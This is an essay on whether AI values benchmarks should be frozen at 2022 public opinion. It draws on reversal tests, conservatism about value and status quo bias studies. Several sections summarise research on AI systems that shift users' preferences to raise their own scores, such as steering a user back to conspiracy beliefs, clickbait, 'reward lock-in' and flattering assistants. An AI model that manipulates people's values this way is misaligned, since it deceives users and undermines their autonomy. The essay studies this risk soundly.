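The last of the four replies comes from person-affecting ethics, which ignores benefits to people whose existence depends on the choice. If an AI system changed someone's values deeply enough, one could argue that it had replaced her with a different person. The new person's satisfaction would then not benefit the old one. A defender of the 2022 values could say that developers owe the public of 2022 a standard that suits the people they were, and have no duty to please the people chatbots might turn them into.

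Bostrom and Ord accept part of this. They allow that a very radical enhancement might turn somebody into a different person, and that this might be bad for the original one. But they point out that children's minds change enormously as they grow up, and nobody thinks this is bad for the children. Most changes of opinion since 2022 are much smaller than that. A woman who told Gallup in 2022 that she wanted less immigration, and now says the present level is about right, is still the same person. The argument might apply to someone whom a chatbot had drawn into a cult, but it does not justify preserving every answer she would once have given to a pollster.

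The argument also works against the freeze, because some of the people the benchmark will affect were not adults in 2022. The United States had about 260 million adults that year. About 4 million people turn 18 each year, and about 3 million adults die. Leaving immigration aside, about 16 million people have become adults since the middle of 2022, and about 12 million adults have died. So about 6 per cent of today's adults were too young to take part in Gallup's July 2022 poll, and about 5 per cent of the people it was supposed to represent have died. At the same rates, adults who were too young for the poll will make up about a quarter of all adults in 2040 and half by the end of the 2050s, or sooner if we include immigrants.

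These newcomers were already children in 2022 and would have existed whether or not anyone froze a benchmark, so their interests count fully under person-affecting ethics. The same is true of most people who will become adults before 2040.

Generational replacement has so far had little effect on overall public opinion. Even if newcomers' support for a view differed by 30 points from that of the people who have died, replacing 5 per cent of the public would move the overall figure by only 1.5 points. Replacing a quarter would move it by 7.5 points. A 2022 snapshot can therefore remain a usable measure of what the public thinks for several years, but it already raises a problem of fairness, because 16 million people have no say in it.

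A defender of the freeze could accept a benchmark that changes with the population. Pollsters would keep the 2022 answers of people who were adults then, remove those of people who have since died, and survey each new group as it reaches 18. About 94 per cent of the benchmark would still rest on 2022 answers today. But the new adults have grown up with chatbots, so their answers would contain the AI influence the freeze was meant to exclude. The defender would have to choose between leaving out new adults and letting in AI influence at a rate set by births and deaths.

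### Valuing things because they exist

Bostrom and Ord said they knew of no other arguments that could meet the burden of proof in the case of intelligence, but they allowed that there might be some, and Clarke thinks they missed one. So even if all four arguments for keeping the values of 2022 fail, that does not yet show that someone who defends those values is biased.

Conservatism about value is another plausible reason to keep the values of 2022. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argues in "Rescuing Conservatism" that we have reason to preserve existing valuable things, even when we could replace them with things of equal or greater value. Nebel explains that this covers practices and traditions as well as objects. We have some reason to prevent the destruction of the *Mona Lisa* even if a slightly better painting would take its place. In the Book of Job, God lets Satan destroy Job's children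 and later gives Job ten more, but the new children do not make up for the loss of the first.

Nebel uses the principle to defend status quo bias, in the broad sense that includes preferences that are not mistakes. Someone who opposes both raising and lowering intelligence could answer the reversal test by saying that either change would damage something valuable that exists now, such as our present ways of life. Nebel calls this only a partial rescue, because the benefits of greater intelligence might still outweigh the loss.

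The principle also undermines the reasoning about peaks. On the earlier scale, 70 is the best setting and each point away from it loses one unit of value. If any change, however small, also destroys something worth 2 units, a society at 60 loses by moving to 61, because it gains 1 unit and gives up 2. A society at 20 or 90 also loses by moving one point in either direction. Every setting is therefore a local optimum for small steps, so it is no coincidence that the present one is. A jump from 60 to 65 is still worthwhile, because it gains 5 units and gives up 2. But if smaller steps destroyed proportionately less, small improvements could be worthwhile again.

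This way of passing the test gives no special reason to keep the values of 2022, because it applies equally to whatever values people hold at the time. In 2012 it would have supported keeping the opinions of 2012. It also protects only things that are valuable, and Nebel notes that where the status quo contains injustice, keeping it preserves something bad. Somebody would therefore have to decide, using their own values, which opinions of 2022 were worth conserving.

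The soundness of the principle is also disputed. *Against Conservatism About Value*, a blog post, reports that the philosopher Richard Chappell considers the principle the best objection to utilitarianism he has encountered. The post rejects it because people are known to have an irrational attachment to the status quo, and conservatism about value turns this attachment into a theory. This is a good reason for suspicion, but it does not explain away every case. Someone who thinks that Job should mourn his first children does not seem to be making the same mistake as someone who keeps a mug merely because it is the one he was given.

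*Warrants to conserve* (2021) tries to avoid the suspicion of status quo bias altogether. It finds four answers in Cohen to the question of why we should conserve valuable things, criticises three and develops the fourth, which holds that certain properties of a thing directly justify conserving it. The justification therefore doesn't depend on the thing being the status quo. A defender of 2022 could adopt this view, but would then have to name a property that the opinions of 2022 had and today's lack. The obvious candidate is that people formed them without chatbots, which repeats the argument that 2022 was the last date free of AI influence.

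*Conservatisms about the Valuable* (Nebel 2021) distinguishes existential, attitudinal and object-affecting conservatism, and presents the last as the way to avoid problems with the other two. Burning a painting clearly affects the painting, but it is much harder to say what object is harmed when members of the public change their minds about immigration, since the people are still there and can still judge for themselves.

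Another problem with the freeze is that it preserves only a record of people's values. Suppose that many people in 2022 valued looking after their elderly parents at home, and that the custom is dying out. Cohen's principle gives us a reason to keep the custom alive, perhaps by paying carers or giving people time off work. Judging chatbots by a 2022 poll would preserve only the evidence that the custom once existed. Chatbots might then help by encouraging people to keep the custom, but that would be an attempt to influence public values with AI.

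### Restoring what has gone

Cohen's principle protects what exists, so it does not cover opinions from 2022 that the public no longer holds. Nebel says the deeper reason he defends for keeping something applies only if that thing is the status quo.

He illustrates the point with a model by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which people's preferences depend on where they start. Write ≻ₓ for the preferences that a person has while x is the status quo. A conservative who has x may prefer it to y, and one who has y may prefer that to x:

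x ≻ₓ y and y ≻ᵧ x.

These preferences are consistent because the person has them at different times. Now let x be the opinions of 2022 and y those of 2026, and suppose that both are valuable. The conservative had a reason to resist the change in 2022 and has a reason to resist changing back in 2026. This makes sense for the same reason that Job can regret losing his first children and still have good reason to refuse to exchange his later children for them.

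Nebel opens his paper with a case that seems to show that restoration can sometimes be right. In 1985 the Coca-Cola Company replaced its old formula with New Coke, which had done much better in blind tastings. Customers objected to losing the old drink, and the company successfully brought it back. Nebel doubts that the old formula was valuable for its own sake, though he allows that some people might see it as part of their culture. Bringing it back was reasonable because the company still had the recipe and customers still wanted the drink. A 2022 poll similarly records the public's old opinions, but if the public still wanted those opinions, it would still hold them, and today's polls would show it.

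A conservative might base the principle on people's attachments instead of on what exists, since people can remain attached to something after it is gone. This would explain why people rebuild a cathedral after a fire, and it would give some support to restoring old customs that many people miss. But only the attachments of people alive now would count, so a developer would have to ask today's public how much it misses the values of 2022 and take the answer into account in the benchmark.

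Another familiar reason for restoring something is that somebody took it wrongfully. A museum should return a stolen painting even if its visitors love it and the family that lost it has since bought a better one. Similarly, if a company had used chatbots to manipulate people out of their opinions, those people would have a complaint even if they later became content with the change. This reason depends on the wrong, whatever the value of what existed before. It would justify restoring only the opinions that manipulation had changed, and not those that people had changed for themselves.

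## The double reversal test, and whether a frozen benchmark keeps AI out

Two people can support a 2022 values benchmark for different reasons. One dislikes AI changing what people think, and the other liked what people thought in 2022. The simple reversal test does not easily tell them apart, because both may object whether opinion moves up or down. The double reversal test separates them better, because people have to judge the same result reached in two different ways.

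### The poisoned water

In Bostrom and Ord's example, a hazardous chemical gets into the water supply and will cause everyone mild brain damage. Nobody can remove it, and there is no other source of water. Scientists have just developed a safe, affordable gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence enough to offset the damage. Surely people should take it. Many years later, the chemical is about to disappear from the water. People will recover from the damage and, because the therapy is permanent, end up more intelligent than they were before the accident. Should they prevent this by poisoning the water themselves or having brain surgery?

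Bostrom and Ord think this would be absurd. But if nobody prevents the rise in intelligence, people will be exactly as intelligent as if they had taken the therapy without any poisoning. Anyone content with one outcome should therefore be content with the other. The general form of the test is as follows.

1. Someone thinks that raising a quantity and lowering it would both be bad.
2. Suppose that a natural cause is about to move the quantity in one direction. Would it be good to offset this, so that the quantity stays where it is?
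3. If so, suppose that the natural cause is later about to disappear. Would it be good to undo the earlier intervention?
4. If not, there is a strong initial case that the intervention would have been good even without the natural cause.

The test relies on two senses of "status quo", the current level of intelligence and whatever happens if nobody intervenes. Someone who cared only about keeping the current level would take the therapy and later poison the water, while someone who cared only about not intervening would refuse the therapy. A person who takes the therapy and then leaves the water clean has followed neither rule throughout, and probably thinks greater intelligence is good.

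The answer at step 3 also takes account of the four replies to the simple test. A person who is happy to let the population become cleverer has presumably allowed for the difficulty of adjusting, the risks and the effect on people already alive. But the example is weakened by the repellent ways of undoing the change. Someone might refuse to poison a reservoir and still think that people were better off before. To rule this out, one can ask the question again, supposing that a harmless pill would reverse the change.

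### A propaganda campaign and an honest chatbot

A similar case can help tell apart the two defenders of 2022. In July 2022, 38 per cent of Americans wanted less immigration. Suppose a campaign of invented crime stories is about to raise this to 48 per cent. Meanwhile, many people ask chatbots about immigration and get honest, accurate answers. They remember what they learn, and it lowers the figure by 10 points, so the figure stays at 38. Some years later, the campaign runs out of money and people forget its stories, so the figure will now fall to 28. Should anyone push it back to 38, perhaps by having chatbots argue for less immigration?

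| What people do | Share wanting less immigration during the campaign | Share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Keep chatbots out of the subject | 48 | 38 |
| Allow honest discussion, then leave opinion alone | 38 | 28 |
| Allow honest discussion, then push opinion back | 38 | 38 |

Someone who would keep chatbots out of the subject prefers a misled public to one that AI has corrected. The discussion would have kept opinion exactly where it was in 2022, so they must object to AI as a cause rather than to a change in opinion. If they would also object to librarians and newspapers correcting the stories, they object to any deliberate correction, which is a stranger view. Objecting only to AI is consistent, but it gives the 38 per cent figure no special merit. A poll taken during the campaign, after chatbots had corrected the stories, would match the 2022 poll on this question, and this person would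 still have to reject it as a benchmark.

Someone who would allow the discussion and later push opinion back to 38 is attached to the 2022 figure itself. They accepted AI influence when it kept the figure in place and now want more of it for the same purpose, so a dislike of AI influence cannot explain their choices. Under the simple reversal test, they have to show that 38 is better than 28.

A defender might answer that nobody should push people's opinions back and that only the benchmark should stay at 38. AI systems would then score badly for agreeing with a public that had reached its opinions through accurate information. That makes sense if the defender objects to AI causing the change. But if the defender was happy for chatbots to counter the propaganda, it is hard to see what is wrong with the 28.

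Many people would probably allow the discussion and then leave opinion alone. By Bostrom and Ord's reasoning, they have a strong initial reason to think it would also have been fine for honest discussion with AI to move opinion from 38 to 28 without any campaign. They object to dishonest influence, not to AI influence as such. A benchmark that suits their views would move with public opinion to 28.

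In the reverse case, the campaign consists of invented stories about the benefits of immigration, and accurate information raises the share of people who want less immigration. Opinion ends up at 48 after the campaign. Someone who would leave the public alone at 28 but push it back from 48 has a view about immigration and should defend it as one.

### Where the two cases differ

Bostrom and Ord specify a natural cause, but propaganda is something people do to each other. Countering it may therefore seem good because it remedies a wrong, whatever the result. Bostrom and Ord mostly set aside the idea that the value of a situation depends on how it arose, but a defender of the 2022 benchmark may care mainly about that. Suppose instead that no one is to blame: a run of cold winters leads people to doubt that the climate is warming, and chatbots explain the difference between weather and climate.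 When normal winters return, people will be more concerned about warming than they were in 2022. Few would want to lower that concern again, so the answer doesn't seem to depend on whether someone did wrong.

A more serious difference is that almost everyone thinks more intelligence is better than less, whereas people disagree about immigration. Where no direction is clearly better, pushing back can be reasonable. Bostrom and Ord accept this about height, because clothes and buildings fit the heights people have now. People who had taken growth hormone to offset a fall in height might have reason to stop once the cause of the fall had gone. Someone who pushes opinion back to 38 would need to point to something that fits opinion at 38 as buildings fit people's current heights. The laws of 2022 might, but legislators can change laws to suit the public, and in a democracy they are supposed to.

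The gene therapy also works whether or not there is poison in the water, but honest discussion may work only while there are invented stories to refute. If the chatbots only refuted those stories, opinion would return to 38 once people forgot them. It falls to 28 only if people also learned things that would have changed their minds even without the stories, such as how the visa system works. The effect is also unlikely to be permanent. In the longest follow-up of persuasive conversations with AI, about a seventh of the effect remained after several months. If a seventh of the 10 points survived, opinion would settle at about 36.6, and hardly anyone would bother to push it back.

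In a note, Bostrom and Ord imagine their case repeated, with a series of poisonings that each lead to a new therapy and a further gain. They ask whether people should stop at any point, and expect the answer to be no. For public opinion, the answer may well be yes. Three campaigns, each offset by a lasting 10 points, would take the figure from 38 to 28, 18 and then 8. Someone who was content with 28 could think 8 was too low. They could also worry that AI had by then shifted public opinion by 30 points. An objection to AI as a cause may therefore be an objection to the amount of influence, which a single round of the test will not show.

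Finally, Bostrom and Ord admit that there may be a moral difference between causing a result and allowing it. Letting opinion settle at 28 after a campaign is not quite the same as setting out to lower it to 28. This difference matters to someone who thinks that nobody should try to change other people's opinions, but less to someone who wants a public free of AI influence, because the chatbots contributed 10 points either way.

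### What an AI system does with an old record

Someone who would keep chatbots out of the propaganda case wants AI to have no part in forming public opinion. Freezing the benchmark serves that aim only if an AI system that has to satisfy the old opinions has no reason to change people's current ones. Carroll and colleagues tested this idea mathematically. In their model, a person is always in one of several "cognitive states," which cover beliefs and moods as well as preferences. Each state has its own reward function for scoring the system's actions, and the system's objective has to specify which function counts at each step.

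The "initial reward" objective uses the person's starting function throughout. If R₀ is that function and a₁ to a_H are the system's actions over H steps, the system maximises

R₀(a₁) + R₀(a₂) + … + R₀(a_H).

Developers often train AI systems in a similar way. They collect people's judgments, build a model of those judgments and train a system to score well against it. Keswani and colleagues likewise observe that such methods assume preferences stay the same. A freeze would therefore extend an assumption that developers already make.

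In the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, such a system leaves him alone if he starts as a non-believer, as a defender of freezing would hope. If he starts as a believer and later has doubts, it steers him back to believing. Updating the record occasionally may not help, because once the system has brought Bob back, he will again say he wants to see conspiracy theories.

So the freeze protects Bob only if the system records his values before he believes the conspiracy theories, and we cannot tell from the mathematics whether it did. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Diana, who is lying tired on the couch and does not want her AI personal trainer to nudge her into exercise. Once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudges and would even want them for times when she is tired. The numbers in her case are the same as in Bob's, but a system that keeps to the values it first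 recorded leaves her on the couch, which many people would think worse than changing her mind. We have to judge the opinions of the public of 2022 to know whether it resembles Bob before the conspiracy theories, Bob after them or Diana on the couch, and a frozen benchmark was supposed to make that judgment unnecessary.

A system with an old record may also prevent changes that have nothing to do with AI. Carroll and colleagues describe a cooking game in which a person and a robot make soup together. The person can put onions in pots or deliver finished dishes, and enjoys each task more after doing it. Let θ be the weight they give to onions, from 0 to 1. Putting an onion in a pot changes θ to (1 + θ)/2, and delivering a dish halves it. Suppose the person starts at θ = 0, wanting only to deliver dishes, but picks up an onion. Using it would help the team's score but raise θ to ½. According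 to Carroll and colleagues, a robot that serves the original preference would therefore get in the person's way.

A system can also change people's values by serving their old ones. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Derek, adapted from Parfit's discussion of his own wish to be a poet. Derek wants above all to write poetry, even if it makes him unhappy, and his AI assistant can motivate him to do it. Once he is a poet he hates the life, a loss of 10 units a step, but by his original values the assistant should keep encouraging him. Something similar could happen to a public. Suppose that most people in 2022 wanted more working from home, that AI systems helped bring it about, and that people then found it lonely and changed their minds. Systems that served the 2022 values would keep promoting working from home.

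How much of this applies to a values benchmark depends on what developers do with it. If they only compare a chatbot's answers with a poll, planning ahead wouldn't improve the chatbot's score. The danger arises when developers train a system to act over weeks or months toward results that score well by 2022 opinion. But even a system that looks only one step ahead can influence people. In another of the examples, a news feed gets more immediate engagement from clickbait but leaves its readers disillusioned in the longer run. Carroll and colleagues invented all these cases, which show that the failures are possible but not how common they would be.

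They call the result "reward lock-in" and distinguish it from the lock-in of a whole society's values because it concerns one person's dealings with one system, though they say the two may overlap where a system is pervasive and people use it for a long time. A frozen public benchmark is closer to the society-wide kind, because every system would follow the same old record.

### Eight objectives and what is wrong with them

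Dropping the freeze does not solve the problem either, because all eight of the objectives that Carroll and colleagues compared have flaws.

| Objective | Values that judge the system's actions | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person holds at each moment | It can pay to change them |
| Final reward | Those the person holds at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
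| Initial reward | Those the person held at the start | Lock-in, or pushing people away from where they started |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have held at each moment without the AI | The AI cannot help anyone to better values, and may still influence them |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those held at each moment, provided the AI does not alter how they develop | Often the AI may only do nothing |
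| Myopic reward | Current values, looking one step ahead | Clickbait, and less capable systems |
| Privileged reward | One set chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Unambiguous improvement | All the values the person could come to hold, each of which must rate the AI at least as good as inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

Tracking resembles the real-time objective, and a permanent freeze at 2022 combines the initial and privileged objectives. The last objective, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, would be hard to apply to a public. If some people could come to want more immigration and others less, almost any answer to a question about immigration would be worse than no answer according to someone's possible values.

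The natural-shifts objective is the most direct rival to freezing, because it also aims to exclude AI influence. It lets the record of people's values change as those values would have changed without AI. The objective scores each action by every set of values a person might hold at time t, and weights each score by the probability that the person would have held those values at t if the AI had done nothing. For a public, the 2026 benchmark would be an estimate of 2026 opinion in a world without AI. It would reflect new adults, changes at the border and anything else that would have happened anyway, whereas a freeze excludes all of these along with AI.

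In the propaganda case, a natural-shifts benchmark would stand at 48 during the campaign and 38 afterwards, so it would exclude AI influence but include a great deal of propaganda. The frozen benchmark would stay at 38 throughout, which looks better here because the campaign was dishonest and temporary. If the number of people crossing the border had doubled and moved opinion to 48, the natural-shifts benchmark would be the more sensible record, and the frozen one would be out of date. The objective removes AI influence but does not distinguish among other influences.

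It also fails for Derek. Without the assistant he would never have become a poet and would have kept his ambition, so his values in the world without AI are the same as his starting ones. The assistant again encourages him into a life he hates.

Nobody can observe the world without AI, which is a greater problem for a public than for a toy example. Carroll and colleagues define AI influence by comparison with an inactive system, but acknowledge that inaction can be hard to define. In their news-feed case, they treated showing ordinary news as inaction and called the choice somewhat arbitrary. For the 2022 question, somebody would have to decide whether the world without AI still has recommendation algorithms. A pollster could survey people who never use chatbots, but these people probably differ from users in other ways, and they talk to users and read what chatbots have written. A frozen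 poll is more practical because its data already exist.

### How an old record can hold a public back

Carroll and colleagues' system influences people when doing so raises its score. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind model something simpler, in which an assistant draws its user towards its own record of the user's values merely by behaving consistently with that record. Each simulated person's values change at every step for four reasons. There is a small random movement, which stands for experimenting. There is a pull towards the average of the person's contacts, a pull towards the assistant's record, and a pull towards the values that best fit present circumstances. The record meanwhile moves a fraction λ of the way towards the person's current values. Written out, with V for the person's values, N for the average of their contacts, M for the record and E for the best-fitting values,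 the change in V at each step is

random movement + s(N − V) + α(M − V) + w(E − V),

where s, α and w are the strengths of the three pulls.

The researchers simulated 1,000 pairs, each made up of a person and an assistant, and described each set of values with 60 numbers. In one experiment they suddenly moved the best-fitting values by 0.8 on axes that run from −1 to 1, and counted the steps until average welfare returned to 90 per cent of its earlier level. Recovery became sharply slower when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1, which meant a strong pull towards a record that hardly updated. In another run, they moved the best-fitting values by 1.5 at step 30 of 150. With α at 0.1, people's values fitted badly for a while and then recovered quickly. With α at 0.5, their values continued to fit badly, and they kept using their assistants heavily because person and record still agreed.

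For circumstances that change at a steady speed, Tomašev and colleagues derive how far behind people end up. The lag, measured in steps' worth of change, is

(α + λ) / (λw).

The table applies this formula with the researchers' default values, α = 0.1 and w = 0.05. The last column uses an extension of the model in which institutions also respond to what the public thinks, so a lagging public slows them too. It assumes that institutions respond as quickly as people learn, and gives the speed of change as a share of what it would be if institutions did not wait for the public.

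| Assistant's record | People's lag behind circumstances | Speed of change when institutions follow the public |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 20 steps | 50% |
| Copies people's values at every step (λ = 1) | 22 steps | 48% |
| Updates slowly (λ = 0.1) | 40 steps | 33% |
| Hardly updates (λ = 0.01) | 220 steps | 8% |

These figures are a problem for defenders of freezing. If AI influence is the difference between what people think and what they would have thought without AI, the assistant that copies people's values at every step has the least influence, and the one that hardly updates has the most. At λ = 0 the lag grows without limit. After a single change in circumstances, people with a frozen assistant would move only w/(α + w) of the way towards the new best-fitting values, which is a third with the numbers above. Contact with other people would not close this gap. The researchers prove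 that when everyone faces the same circumstances, the strength of social influence does not affect the average person's path.

Part of the explanation is that the assistant in the basic model has no leanings of its own and can only pull people towards what they used to think. The defender fears a chatbot that leans in some direction and takes the public with it, which the basic model leaves out. An extension comes closer by keeping each assistant's record near a fixed set of values that is the same for everyone. Tomašev and colleagues had in mind the written principles that companies give their models, but a 2022 benchmark that developers trained on could serve the same purpose.

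Suppose that two groups live in different circumstances and have no contact, that the best values for them are +1 and −1, and that the fixed values are 0. Suppose also that the fixed values affect the record as strongly as the person does. With the numbers used above, the groups settle at +0.5 and −0.5, so the fixed values have drawn them together even without contact. A defender of the freeze can reasonably say that the opinions of the 2022 public make a better fixed point than the preferences of a company. But that is an argument about which influence AI should have, and the freeze was supposed to remove AI's influence.

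There are two reasons to think the model exaggerates the danger. First, a poll records a spread of answers. A chatbot could match the 2022 spread by setting out the main views on immigration and the support each had, and it is not obvious that this would pull users towards any of them. Second, people may abandon an assistant that is out of touch. In the model, the chance that someone uses their assistant is exp(−5d²), where d is the distance between their values and its record. This is 29 per cent at a distance of 0.5 and under 1 per cent at a distance of 1. But the model keeps the pull α constant however little people use the assistant, so even an obviously outdated one influences them at full strength. This assumption would be less unrealistic if assistants flattered their users. If an assistant's agreeable manner hid four-fifths of the mismatch, measured as d², the chance of use at a distance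 of 1 would be 37 per cent.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest weakening the assistant's pull when people are out of step with their circumstances. In their simulations, this is not enough if the record stays out of date, because people adapt while the pull is weak and then get drawn back towards where they were when it returns to normal. Also updating the record faster largely avoids this. A developer who kept the 2022 benchmark and only made chatbots more reticent during rapid change could expect the same problem afterwards.

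All these results depend on the assumption that people do better the closer they are to the best-fitting values. The researchers do not claim that fitting in is morally right. They admit that their model does not distinguish healthy from harmful change, and that holding people to their earlier values might protect them if, for example, society were abandoning human rights. On the other side, Kanwal and Tran warn that when preferences change over time, a snapshot of them may misrepresent people's longer-term commitments.

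The propaganda case shows how much depends on the assumption. If the campaign succeeds and 48 per cent becomes the opinion that best helps people get along with their neighbours, the model treats 48 as the best fit and a record that stays at 38 as a failure. If the public moves because the border has changed, a record that stays at 38 has actually failed. Anyone using the simulations to argue for or against freezing first has to decide which of these cases the changes since 2022 resemble, and the answer may differ between survey questions.

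## Whether loss aversion and familiarity explain the choice of 2022

Someone who would push public opinion back to its 2022 level is attached to that level for its own sake. Psychologists have described several biases that could cause this attachment. Most of them usually favour leaving things alone, so they are easy to confuse, but they lead to different choices when someone in 2026 picks the date of a snapshot.

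### What each bias would lead someone to choose

Loss aversion makes people weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. The endowment effect makes people value a thing more once they own it. Omission bias makes people prefer a larger harm from doing nothing to a smaller harm from acting. Scott Eidelman and colleagues added existence bias and longevity bias, the unthinking assumptions that whatever exists is good and that whatever has lasted is better. The mere exposure effect makes people like a thing more after repeated contact with it, and nostalgia is fondness for a remembered time.

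| Cause | What it favours | Likely choice in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo bias | The existing arrangement | Current opinion, or whichever snapshot developers already use |
| Loss aversion | Whatever state the person counts losses from | 2022, if the person counts from the release of ChatGPT |
| Endowment effect | What the person owns, perhaps including opinions | A year when the public shared the person's present views |
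| Omission bias | Not intervening | Whatever happens by default |
| Existence and longevity bias | What exists, especially if it is old | Current opinion, or opinions that have held for decades |
| Mere exposure | The familiar | The years the person knows best, which depend on age |
| Nostalgia | A remembered period | Often a year well before 2022, again depending on age |

Only loss aversion favors 2022 in particular, and only for people who measure gains and losses from that year. They probably do so because they believe chatbots began to change opinion then. If so, their belief about AI explains why they choose 2022, and loss aversion makes them more attached to that year than the belief alone would justify.

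Status quo bias is a poor explanation for the choice of 2022, because the opinions of that year are no longer the status quo.

### Gifts that people would not exchange

In the best-known demonstration of the endowment effect, Knetsch (1989), *The Endowment Effect and Evidence of Nonreversible Indifference Curves*, gave coffee mugs to 76 students at the University of Victoria and large Swiss chocolate bars to another 87. After a short questionnaire, the students could exchange their gift for the other one by holding up a piece of coloured paper. In the mug group 89 per cent kept their gift, and in the chocolate group 90 per cent did. A third group of 55 simply chose between the two, and 56 per cent took the mug.

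If ownership made no difference, about 44 per cent of the mug owners and 56 per cent of the chocolate owners would have traded. Only 11 and 10 per cent did, about a fifth of the expected number. In a second experiment, Knetsch found that students who had chocolate bars valued them at about $1.83 each, while students who would have had to pay for them valued them at about $0.90.

The endowment effect is weaker outside the classroom. *The Endowment Effect in the General Population* (Fehr and Kübler, 2022) used a long-running household survey in Germany. Interviewers gave each household a towel or a notebook worth about 5 euros and offered an exchange at the end of the interview. In about 2,800 decisions, 32 per cent of people traded. Without an effect of ownership, 50 per cent would have traded, so nearly two-thirds of the expected trades took place.

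Fehr and Kübler also measured loss aversion, by asking people whether they would accept bets with an even chance of winning 45 euros or losing a sum between 5 and 55 euros. The people who disliked these bets most were no more likely to keep their gift. This is some evidence against the usual explanation of the endowment effect, but Fehr and Kübler do not regard it as conclusive, since people may react differently to losing a bet and to giving up a towel.

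A person's own survey answers are the nearest equivalent to the mug, since nobody owns public opinion. The endowment effect would make people favour a benchmark that matches the answers they give now. Someone who still wants less immigration would lean towards the 2022 snapshot, and someone who has changed their mind would lean towards the 2026 one. This looks much like ordinary disagreement about immigration, and a survey would need to ask about both immigration and the choice of benchmark to distinguish the endowment effect from that disagreement.

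### Portfolios, electricity and a town that moved

Samuelson and Zeckhauser named status quo bias in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988). They gave people imaginary decisions, sometimes presenting one option as the existing arrangement and sometimes presenting all the options alike. In one, participants had to choose among four kinds of investment for inherited money. An investment became much more popular when participants were told that much of the money was already in it, even though they were also told that switching would have no significant cost.

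Three decades later, Xiao, Piara and colleagues repeated four of these decisions with two groups of Americans, of 311 and 316 people, in *Revisiting the status quo bias* (2021). They found the bias in three of the four. When participants had to divide a budget between car safety and road safety, the odds that they chose a given split were at least 2.4 times higher if it was the current one than if it was an alternative.

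The exception was the colour of a new car, where the original study found a clear effect and the replication found little. Xiao and colleagues suggest that changing the colour costs almost nothing and involves no uncertainty, whereas people imagining a change of job may think of moving house and losing friends. If they are right, part of what looks like bias in the other decisions may be a reasonable reluctance to face unknown drawbacks. The original study was also rather small. Xiao and colleagues estimate that it had, on average, only a 57 per cent chance of detecting effects of the size it reported.

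Real choices show the same tendency. In California, researchers asked electricity customers to rank six combinations of price and reliability, including the one they already had. Bostrom and Ord report that 60.2 per cent of customers with reliable service preferred what they had, while 5.7 per cent preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group was getting. Among customers with unreliable service, 58.3 per cent preferred to keep it and 5.8 per cent preferred the reliable service. Some of this may be adaptation, since households may have learned to live with power cuts.

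If people treat benchmarks as these customers treated their electricity service, the public in 2026 will prefer the 2026 benchmark, just as the public in 2022 would have preferred the 2022 one.

*Consumer Rationality and the Status Quo* (Hartman, Doane and Woo, 1991), the study of the electricity customers, also cautions that status quo effects can cause serious errors in surveys of what people value. Some people may answer "present level" to Gallup's immigration question because it is the present level, so a snapshot from any year may contain some status quo bias.

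The example closest to the freeze is an anecdote from Samuelson and Zeckhauser, which Xiao and colleagues retell. A mining project forced a small German town to move, and the authorities offered several plans for the new town. The residents chose one much like the old town, whose awkward layout had grown up over centuries. They wanted to keep something they were about to lose, as a defender of 2022 values does. But the case also shows why bias is hard to diagnose, because the residents may have loved their old streets and judged correctly that they would be happier with a copy.

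### The same choice in different words

Loss aversion is easiest to see when a change of wording turns a gain into a loss. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two per cent of this group took the certain option. The other group read that 400 people would die under the certain option, which is the same outcome, and only 22 per cent took it.

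The psychologist David Mandel suspected that readers took "200 people will be saved" to mean *at least* 200. When he added the word "exactly", the gap between the two versions shrank to 59 per cent against 43 per cent. Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson repeated the test in *Exactly* (2013) with about 98 people per version, compared with Mandel's 38 or so, and found a strong effect even with the added word.

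The result has mostly held up, though at a smaller size. FORRT's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists four replications of findings from the original paper and counts all four as successes. Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, reports that a joint effort by 36 teams found an effect 53 to 67 per cent as large as the original. Gaines also put a version about COVID restrictions to 1,000 Americans in the autumn of 2020 and found a gap of only about 5 points, too small to distinguish from chance. He had hoped that a real pandemic would make people think harder, and perhaps it did, but most other replications during the pandemic found a clear effect.

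Prospect theory, the broader theory of choice that includes loss aversion, has also held up in a large replication. IPS News' *The Science Behind Human Irrationality Just Passed a Huge Test* (2020) reports that more than 4,000 people in 19 countries answered nearly every question from the original paper the way its participants had in the 1970s.

Wording also affects moral judgments, which makes this evidence more relevant to a dispute about values. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, a meta-analysis of 109 articles with 49,564 participants, found an average effect of half a standard deviation. If answers follow a bell curve, about 69 per cent of people who read one wording would answer above the average for those who read the other. The true effect is probably smaller, because the researchers found signs that journals had favoured positive results.

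A proposal to update the benchmark can also be described as either a loss or a gain. Moving from Gallup's 2022 figures on immigration to its 2026 figures lowers the share who want less immigration by 9 points and raises the other answers by the same total. A writer could say that the update would erase the views of millions of people, or that it would finally include the views of millions. Expertise may not protect people from the effect of such descriptions. Bostrom and Ord mention a study in which doctors, like patients, changed their preference between surgery and radiation for lung cancer when the researchers described the outcomes in terms of deaths instead of survival.

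The model that Fehr and Kübler use shows how much a loss-averse person would demand before giving something up. Such a person exchanges the old thing for the new only if

value of new ≥ value of old × (1 + ηλ) / (1 + η),

where λ is how many times more a loss weighs than an equal gain, and η is how much gains and losses matter compared with the value of the things themselves. With η = 1 and λ = 2, the new thing has to be half as good again as the old one. A person who starts from the 2022 snapshot will therefore refuse a 2026 snapshot that is 40 per cent better. But a person who starts from the 2026 snapshot will refuse a 2022 snapshot that is 40 per cent better, so loss aversion explains why people stay put and leaves open where they began.

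The psychologists David Gal and Derek Rucker dispute how much loss aversion explains. They argue that much of the evidence for it does not separate it from inertia, a tendency to leave things as they are, which can be sensible when people have no strong preference. A person who keeps a mug, for example, both avoids a loss and does nothing. The German finding that loss aversion did not predict who kept the towel fits their view but does not prove it.

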